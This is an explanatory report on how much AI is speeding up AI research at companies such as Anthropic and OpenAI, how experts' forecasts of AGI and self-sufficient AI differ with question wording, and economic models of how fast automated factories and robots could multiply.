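where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods do nothing until the company has more compute. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models precisely because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

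AI also speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to do well at improvements that are cheap to test, such as better prompts and software around a model. They expect less from agents in pre-training, where testing whether a change works at scale requires a long and expensive run.

Using AI to improve AI research could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose that two processes each account for half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, the total would only halve, so efficiency would double just once. Some processes also have hard limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

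Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could get much better at improving software while improving at the usual pace on work where success is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all kinds of work, but they say a narrow system might discover a method that makes models better at everything.

### What AI companies report about their own research

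The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which calls the use of each Claude model to build the next "closing the loop".

| Anthropic's own figures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code that Claude wrote | over 80% (May 2026) | over 90% (September 2026) |
| Daily code per engineer, relative to 2024 | about 8 times (April to June 2026) | over 45 times (July to September 2026) |

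"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that this is the second-highest level on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At the highest level, AI works with no person involved. Anthropic reports that Claude hasn't reached that level in any area the company measured. At the level below "leads", Claude does large parts of the work under close direction. Over 90% of the work is at that level or above.

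Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, which it sorted into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Claude models therefore rated how much of the work Claude had done. The method alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

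Anthropic explains its figures for code less fully. Infobae points out that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering doesn't define a "contribution" to its code or include how much of Claude's code is used without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics. The jump from 8 to 45 times within a quarter may partly reflect a difference in what Anthropic counted.

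*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Business Standard) reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, the monthly value of that use has exceeded staff costs, excluding pay in shares. These figures measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, not how much research that use produces.

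### Why so much more code hasn't doubled the pace

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That could be consistent with the figures for code.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

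1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 45 times faster, the work as a whole gets only 1.96 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the work would be only twice as fast. The rest of the work, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and checking the results, would then take up nearly all of the researcher's time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a company study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

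These limits would loosen if AI could also review the code and choose the experiments. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If p rises as well as s, the speedup can grow quickly. At p = 0.9 and s = 45, the work gets more than eight times faster.

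Estimates of the overall speedup rely mostly on surveys of people who use AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Mythos Preview. People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Some surveys are also small. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether Opus 4.6 could automate its entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

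### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these figures in a test that doesn't require AI to do all the research. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even with no growth in human staff or training compute. The condition is

r × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

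The last term is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. If r is 1, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort in turn, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, it has grown by about 9% per point. To pass the threshold, it would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

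They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In August, Anthropic judged that research was less than twice as fast, which would mean an average gain of under 4.5% per point over those 16 points. But the latest points may have added much more than the average, since early models could barely help with research.

The threshold is as uncertain as r. If r is 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% gain would exceed it. If r is 0.4, the threshold is about 40%, far above any estimate so far. The condition also leaves out revenue from more capable models, which would make acceleration easier by paying for more chips. Two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

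Naam found that OpenAI's agents have improved more slowly at real research than benchmarks imply, which supports the view that the feedback loop between AI and AI research is still weak. The loop depends on how well AI does real research, so a forecast based on benchmarks would overestimate its strength. However, the agents' success rate on OpenAI's longer research tasks more than doubled between March and October.

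METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before at well-defined tasks. A stronger research loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, could explain this, but so could more spending on training. The loop would speed up progress even without extra spending. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model and how much of the improvement came from methods that AI discovered.

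Companies publish little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic acknowledges in its amended prospectus that it failed to recognise some jumps in its models' abilities until it had finished developing them. The company expects it may soon see a sharp acceleration from AI-assisted research, but it hasn't classified any of its models as passing that threshold.

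## When do experts expect machines to design and repair machines?

An AI company whose models did all of its research would still need people to run power stations, mine quartz for chips and replace broken cooling pumps. Automating AI research is therefore a different milestone from building machines that can design, build and repair machines without people. The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover events related to the second milestone but not the milestone itself, and some of the widest gaps between published forecasts come from comparing dates for different events.

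### Which events do the forecasts date?

The earliest dates are for AI that designs its successor. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites "tentative extrapolations" that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

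These dates are close together, but they refer to different events. Building a successor is harder than finishing a months-long project, because it also involves choosing the projects and deciding when a model is ready. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's forecast is an earlier step than either, because writing code is only part of a project. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), leading companies are close to handing over the execution of research work entirely, and by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These findings don't mean the agents could continue the work without people.

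Loose wording in a survey can lead some experts to answer that a milestone has already been reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll described self-improving AI as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. 26% of respondents said such AI already exists, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a respondent who considers only whether AI helps to create a better version of itself can reasonably answer that it already does.

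The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates for a broader event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date is 2050, provided that AGI arrives before 2100. This definition doesn't require the system to do physical work, and the panel forecasts robotics separately.

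Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about general AI. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each question defines its event by a list of tests. The list for the "first general AI system" is stricter and includes assembling a detailed model car from its instructions. That requires a capable robot, but not one that is cheap or can repair another robot.

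Machines that can do every occupation would need to do both desk work and physical work well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers to forecast two versions of this event. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task, and full automation of labour requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so either event could happen in a world with hardly any robots.

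Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, one of which was installing the electrical wiring in a new home. Researchers gave this an even chance of being feasible within 17 years, or by about 2040. Feasible means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A robot that can wire a house could probably do many repairs, but people would still have to supply its spare parts.

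### What must self-sufficient AI be able to do?

Creating a population of machines that needs no people at all is a much more demanding milestone. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, proposed this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) because she thinks people have watered down the term AGI. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

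To stay switched on, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their power stations, data centres and chips. With hardware similar to today's, this would take many robots. A population that could repair its data centres but not make chips would shrink as its chips wore out.

At first, the systems could easily make more copies of themselves by improving their code so that more copies fit on the same chips. But those improvements would run out, and further growth would require more hardware. The robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which use light to print the circuits), and construct buildings to house the chips and new power stations to run them. This is why Cotra includes mining, electricity and chip-making. If people still do any essential step, the whole population of AI systems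 and robots depends on them. Over the long run, that population would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition of self-sufficient AI requires machines that are already in place. People might still be running power stations after AI becomes able to, and if those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed before the electricity failed. In that respect, self-sufficient AI is harder to reach than HLMI, which only requires that a machine be possible.

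Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She repeats the ten-year figure in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where she also calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests weaker ones, which she expects to matter more for policy. For example, a forecaster could ask how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people need expertise of their own or could simply follow the AI's directions.

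### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds for how much any part of the economy depends on people. Let Y be the output of people and AI working together, M the output if all the people stopped working, and H the output if all the AI stopped. Cotra's estimates for AI research, counted from 2026, are roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning | AI research |
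|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | M > 0 | AI alone produces something, however little | within a couple of years, or by about 2028 |
| Parity | M > H | Losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people | a couple of years later, or about 2030 |
| Supremacy | M > Y | Output would rise if the people left | within another year, or about 2031 |

Farming shows why adequacy is a separate threshold. A modern farm would probably lose well over 90% of its output without its machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because tractors and harvesters don't work by themselves. Machines can therefore contribute a great deal while M is still zero. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort measures how much AI works alongside the company's researchers, not what AI would achieve without them.

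Cotra guesses that AI research would stop within weeks if agents replaced everyone doing it, but she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI has already reached adequacy, the point at which agents could just barely keep the research going without people. Nobody will probably know when that happens, because a company has no reason to hand over its research to agents that are only just good enough to continue it.

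At supremacy, human involvement can only hinder the work, as when a person advises a chess computer. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when a leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace, which puts M above 0.75 × Y. She places that point somewhat beyond parity. She warns that if powerful AI is only a few years away, the choice of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". Her own forecasts vary this much, from about two years for adequacy in AI research to about five for supremacy.

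The same thresholds apply to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI. Production adequacy means that this whole chain can keep producing something without people. That is close to self-sufficiency, so Cotra's 2036 date for self-sufficiency is a rough guide to when production adequacy will arrive. Production supremacy comes well after bare self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks it would imply that people are no use in any physical project with a measurable result, from launching a rocket to mining ore.

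### The dates side by side

The table below lists these forecasts by date. Its figures for HLMI and full automation of labour come from the latest survey by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey. Where a survey or Metaculus date has no probability beside it, it is either a median or the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance.

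| Event | Forecaster | Forecast made | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 (target) |
| AI does "months-long AI R&D projects" | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | September 2026 | mid-2028 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Jack Clark | May 2026 | about 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by end of 2028 |
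| Parity in AI research | Planned Obsolescence | 2026 | about 2030 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| "A completely self-sufficient AI population" | Cotra | January 2026 | more likely than not by early 2036 |
| HLMI: machines do "every task better and more cheaply" | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
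| Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |

Harder events do not always have later forecast dates. Cotra's event requires mines, chip factories and robots, yet her date is 14 years earlier than the expert panel's date for AI that only has to do desk work. AI researchers also put HLMI eight years earlier than the panel put AGI, even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's AGI may cost five times as much as a person. Different people made these forecasts, and they answered different kinds of question. The AI Impacts surveys make it easier to separate these two influences because similar people answered several versions of a question.

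### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences the year before. That was about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results imply a rate of only about 10% for mailing lists of this size.

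Only 15% of the researchers replied, and their opinions might have differed from those of the rest. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for this difference alone would therefore probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

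AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts draws on. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were almost two years old. When the researchers answered, OpenAI's o1 had just come out with a time horizon of about 40 minutes. By publication, the best models had passed 16 hours.

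All four surveys asked about both HLMI and full automation of labour. The table gives the year by which each event had a 50% chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 researchers expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task (HLMI) and 122 years for machines that could do every occupation (full automation of labour). Both dates have since moved earlier. The gap between them has narrowed in years since 2022, but not in proportion. The wait for full automation of labour was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

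Some older surveys are hard to compare with these because they use the same name for a different event. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They reported an even chance of this around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The even-chance date is similar to the latest HLMI date, but it refers to a less demanding event.

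### Why do two similar questions get answers decades apart?

In all four surveys, researchers expected full automation of labour to come decades after HLMI. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the survey result surprising and say they don't know the reason, though they suggest several possible explanations.

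Perhaps no individual researcher made this mistake. AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random, and in 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labour. Because they were assigned at random, the second group is unlikely to have simply been more sceptical about AI.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those who answered the other question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 curves and found a 20% chance of full automation of labour by 2051, compared with just over 50% for HLMI. If the two events were otherwise identical, disruption would need at least a 60% chance of holding automation back in 2051. By 2110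 the chances are 50% and 80%, and the same calculation gives about 38%. Researchers would therefore have to think that a disaster will probably be holding back science in 2051 but that science will often have recovered by 2110, which would be an odd view for a large group to share.

Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", which would fit with slower progress in robotics than in software. But their answers to another question don't suggest that they had mechanics and plumbers in mind. Just before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Apart from healthcare, these mostly don't involve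 much hands-on work.

It seems more likely that naming the hardest case changed the answer. Respondents first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would take even longer. Labour can't be fully automated until that last occupation is. The HLMI question is just as strict because it covers "every task", but without a prompt people may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one. The 2023 answers give slight evidence of this. Researchers expected HLMI in 24 years but AI that solves long-standing problems in mathematics in 27, even though HLMI would have to be able to solve those problems too.

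Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility. The phrase "automation of labour" brings to mind empty offices and factories more than "machine intelligence" does, and replacing every worker would take far longer than inventing the machines. AI Impacts had tested its questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, but this may not have removed the confusion. A future survey could ask some researchers about HLMI only after they had named the hardest occupation to automate. If their HLMI dates moved towards 2100, the order of the questions would account for much of the gap.

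The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it isn't a product of AI Impacts' method, which fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Among the 2023 respondents whom AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation of labour. The median is the sensible summary here because a few people gave such large numbers for full automation of labour that the mean answer was 784,000 years.

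Averaging also hides how divided researchers are. Adamczewski examined the chances that individual researchers would give to full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. A date such as 2116 falls between these two groups, so few researchers may hold that view.

Adamczewski recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast, partly because the press had reported the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations. His combined figures for the 2023 survey are a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the answers is reasonable if the two questions describe one event in different words, but if researchers understood them as different events, the combined date isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining them.

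### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It gave the other half three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability that the event would happen within each. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should produce the same forecast.

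In 2023, researchers who gave their forecasts as years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, in 2040. Those who gave probabilities implied 34 years, or 2057. Grace and colleagues explain that they gave both groups equal weight to reach the published date of 2047, because nobody knows which form of answer is more accurate.

When AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of arriving, the median raw answer was 20 years away. When it asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. Perhaps people who see the three periods treat them as a sensible range and spread their probabilities across it, while people who have to supply a year may settle on the first date that feels plausible.

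Researchers' answers also depended on how the question was asked when it concerned shop assistants, an occupation they know from daily life. When AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be able to do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when it asked other researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

### Conditional dates and predicted opinions

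The expert panel's AGI date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that condition, the panel put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Removing the condition moves the date. The chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which lies about halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional date is therefore in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because it multiplies the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. Still, someone who sets the 2050 from this panel beside the 2042 from AI Impacts, which has no condition that the event happens at all, will underestimate how much the two groups differ.

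The experts on the panel had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear criterion, but an expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040 might answer 2045 because they expect colleagues to argue about it until then. The remaining 20% likewise includes both the chance that AGI doesn't arrive within a century and the chance that it does but the panel doesn't agree that it exists.

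In 2025 similar wording led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport one of its own forecasts. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI condenses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. A blogger who writes as titotal and other readers objected that the experts had answered a different question, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected statement is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say that the rapid scenario best matches the state of AI.

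An expert who predicts that 23% of panel members will choose "rapid" to describe AI in 2030 doesn't necessarily see a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert may be certain that AI will be impressive but ambiguous enough to split the panel this way, and see no chance of a world that most people would call rapid. Another expert would give the same answer if they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and otherwise expected nobody to. Panel members also choose the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that every feat in the scenario has come true.

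### How much of the spread comes from the question?

The 2023 survey lets us directly compare the effect of wording with the disagreement that remains when people answer the same question. The table includes only researchers who gave the number of years until a 50% chance.

| Question | Earlier end (15th percentile) | Median | Later end (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
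| Full automation of labour | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplies the median wait by 3.5, and asking for probabilities instead of years roughly doubles the wait for HLMI. But when researchers answer the same question in the same form, the wait at the later end of the range is about seven times the wait at the earlier end for HLMI, and ten times for full automation of labour. Wording explains much of the difference between two headline dates, but less than half of the disagreement between individual researchers, even in proportional terms. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

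Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot.

Whether Cotra is an outlier also depends on which survey question her date is compared with. Her date of early 2036 for self-sufficient AI is six years before the latest survey's date for HLMI and 62 years before its date for full automation of labour. Neither is quite the same event as self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need to cut hair, teach children or do anything more cheaply than people do. But its mines, factories and robots would have to be built and running, whereas the survey asked only about machines that somebody could build.

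## How fast could machines that build machines multiply?

How soon self-sufficient AI could have the mines, factories and robots it needs depends on who builds them. People can run only as many factories as there are workers for, but robots and factories could build more robots and factories, a process called the industrial feedback loop. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give that name to a rapid form of this loop and roughly estimate its speed. Machines across a whole network of factories would make parts for other machines until the network had produced everything it contains, including the robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

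### Why it would start later and run more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate desk work, including AI research, before physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy. Desk work also leaves behind documents and notes that a model can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

Each cycle of the industrial loop takes longer than a cycle of AI improvement. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies straight away, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. Robot technology also improves more slowly. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, the calculations a dollar buys on an AI chip double about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year. They guess that an equivalent improvement in robot technology takes one to four years. That range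 reflects figures from the bank Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by 15% to 20% a year and then found that they had recently fallen by 40%.

The industrial loop may still be the more dependable of the two. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. The research loop fades if new ideas become too hard to find (an r below 1), but the industrial loop can run without them. Twice as many robots, factories and power stations can make about twice as much, including more of themselves, so growth is exponential even if technology stands still. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that this could last only until something like land or energy ran short.

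The two loops would also reinforce each other. Robots could build chip factories, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes, and the extra chips would help train better AI systems, which could design better robots.

Even before robots can do physical work, AI could direct the people who do it, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms, and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs.

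That is probably too high. Well-run firms do well partly because they have good workers, so the first two factors overlap. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output if they have the same machines. In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects a much smaller gain from better management. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

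### Payback time and doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply by comparing what equipment costs with what it produces. They put the capital used in production at 5.4 and the value it adds each year at 2.6, in the same unit of money, so production takes about two years to add as much value as the capital is worth.

A robot considered on its own appears to pay for itself much faster. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, it earns back its price in five months.

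The time a robot takes to pay for itself is different from the time it takes to build another robot. The first robot earns money by working with machine tools, buildings and electricity, and a second robot would need all of those too. Suppose, as an invented example, that each robot works with $400,000 of other equipment. Copying the robot and its equipment would then cost $500,000, or 25 months of the robot's earnings instead of five. The price of the work would also fall once robots were plentiful, so payback would take longer even if factories kept making robots at the same rate.

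Payback time also doesn't account for compounding. New equipment can start producing before the old equipment has paid for itself. If all output goes straight into new equipment, the doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, so a payback time of two years gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years. Wear lengthens the doubling time, to about 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital wears out each year.

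Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year, between the five months and the two years. They favour the shorter end of their range because people would help to make the early robots and existing factories could switch to making them. They also cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have at times doubled about every two years. Those examples support two years better than one. In their appendix, they describe initial doubling times as "on the order of a few years", so one year is only a rough guess. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

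### What happens as robots get cheaper?

Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. How soon that happens depends on the experience curve for robots, and nobody has reliable data on it. The investment firm ARK Invest claims that the cost of robots halves with every doubling of production, but it doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at other industries. They find that costs halve after about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, and after one to ten in most individual sectors. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

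In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would bring the price of a humanoid robot from about $100,000 to $10,000.

Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The formula reaches infinity after six years. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, it takes ten years, and if it doubles after every one, it takes two.

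Davidson and Hadshar end the growth curve at the point where the Earth's energy supply would limit the number of robots. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, it could run 100 trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots doubled three times, the doubling time would shrink from a year to about nine hours. If the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the robots, the doubling time would shrink to less than a second, which no factory could achieve.

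Living things give a more believable limit. Fruit flies can double in number within days, so Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times of days or weeks are eventually possible. They warn that their calculation covers only robots. If factories or power stations got cheaper more slowly than robots, that would slow the growth of everything else.

### The fastest an economy can copy itself

A calculation for the whole economy would include the factories and power stations from the start. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of production but technology otherwise stays the same. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with figures on the equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used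 it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. In an economy with only one good, which serves as material, tool and product, the rate is

g = (1 − a) / k − δ

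Here a is the share of output that production uses up as material, k is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. In an invented economy, 100 machines make 100 new machines a year. Production uses up 30 of the new machines as parts and material, and another 10 replace worn-out ones, which leaves 60 to add to the stock. So a is 0.3, k is 1, δ is 0.1 and g is 0.6. The stock doubles in 0.69 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

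With 402 industries, a and k become large tables, and g is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without running short of one another's products. Binder finds that a fully automated US economy could double its output about once a year. Today's economy takes decades to double because there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

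The technical version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds complications one at a time. This table shows its growth rates converted into doubling times in years.

| Assumption added | Factories keep present hours | Round the clock, with breaks for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
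| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run around the clock, possibly every hour of the week. Even then, once the model includes mining costs and delays, the economy doubles in about a year only if people consume very little or the factories almost never stop. His essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is roughly the result of halving the growth rate without counting construction delays.

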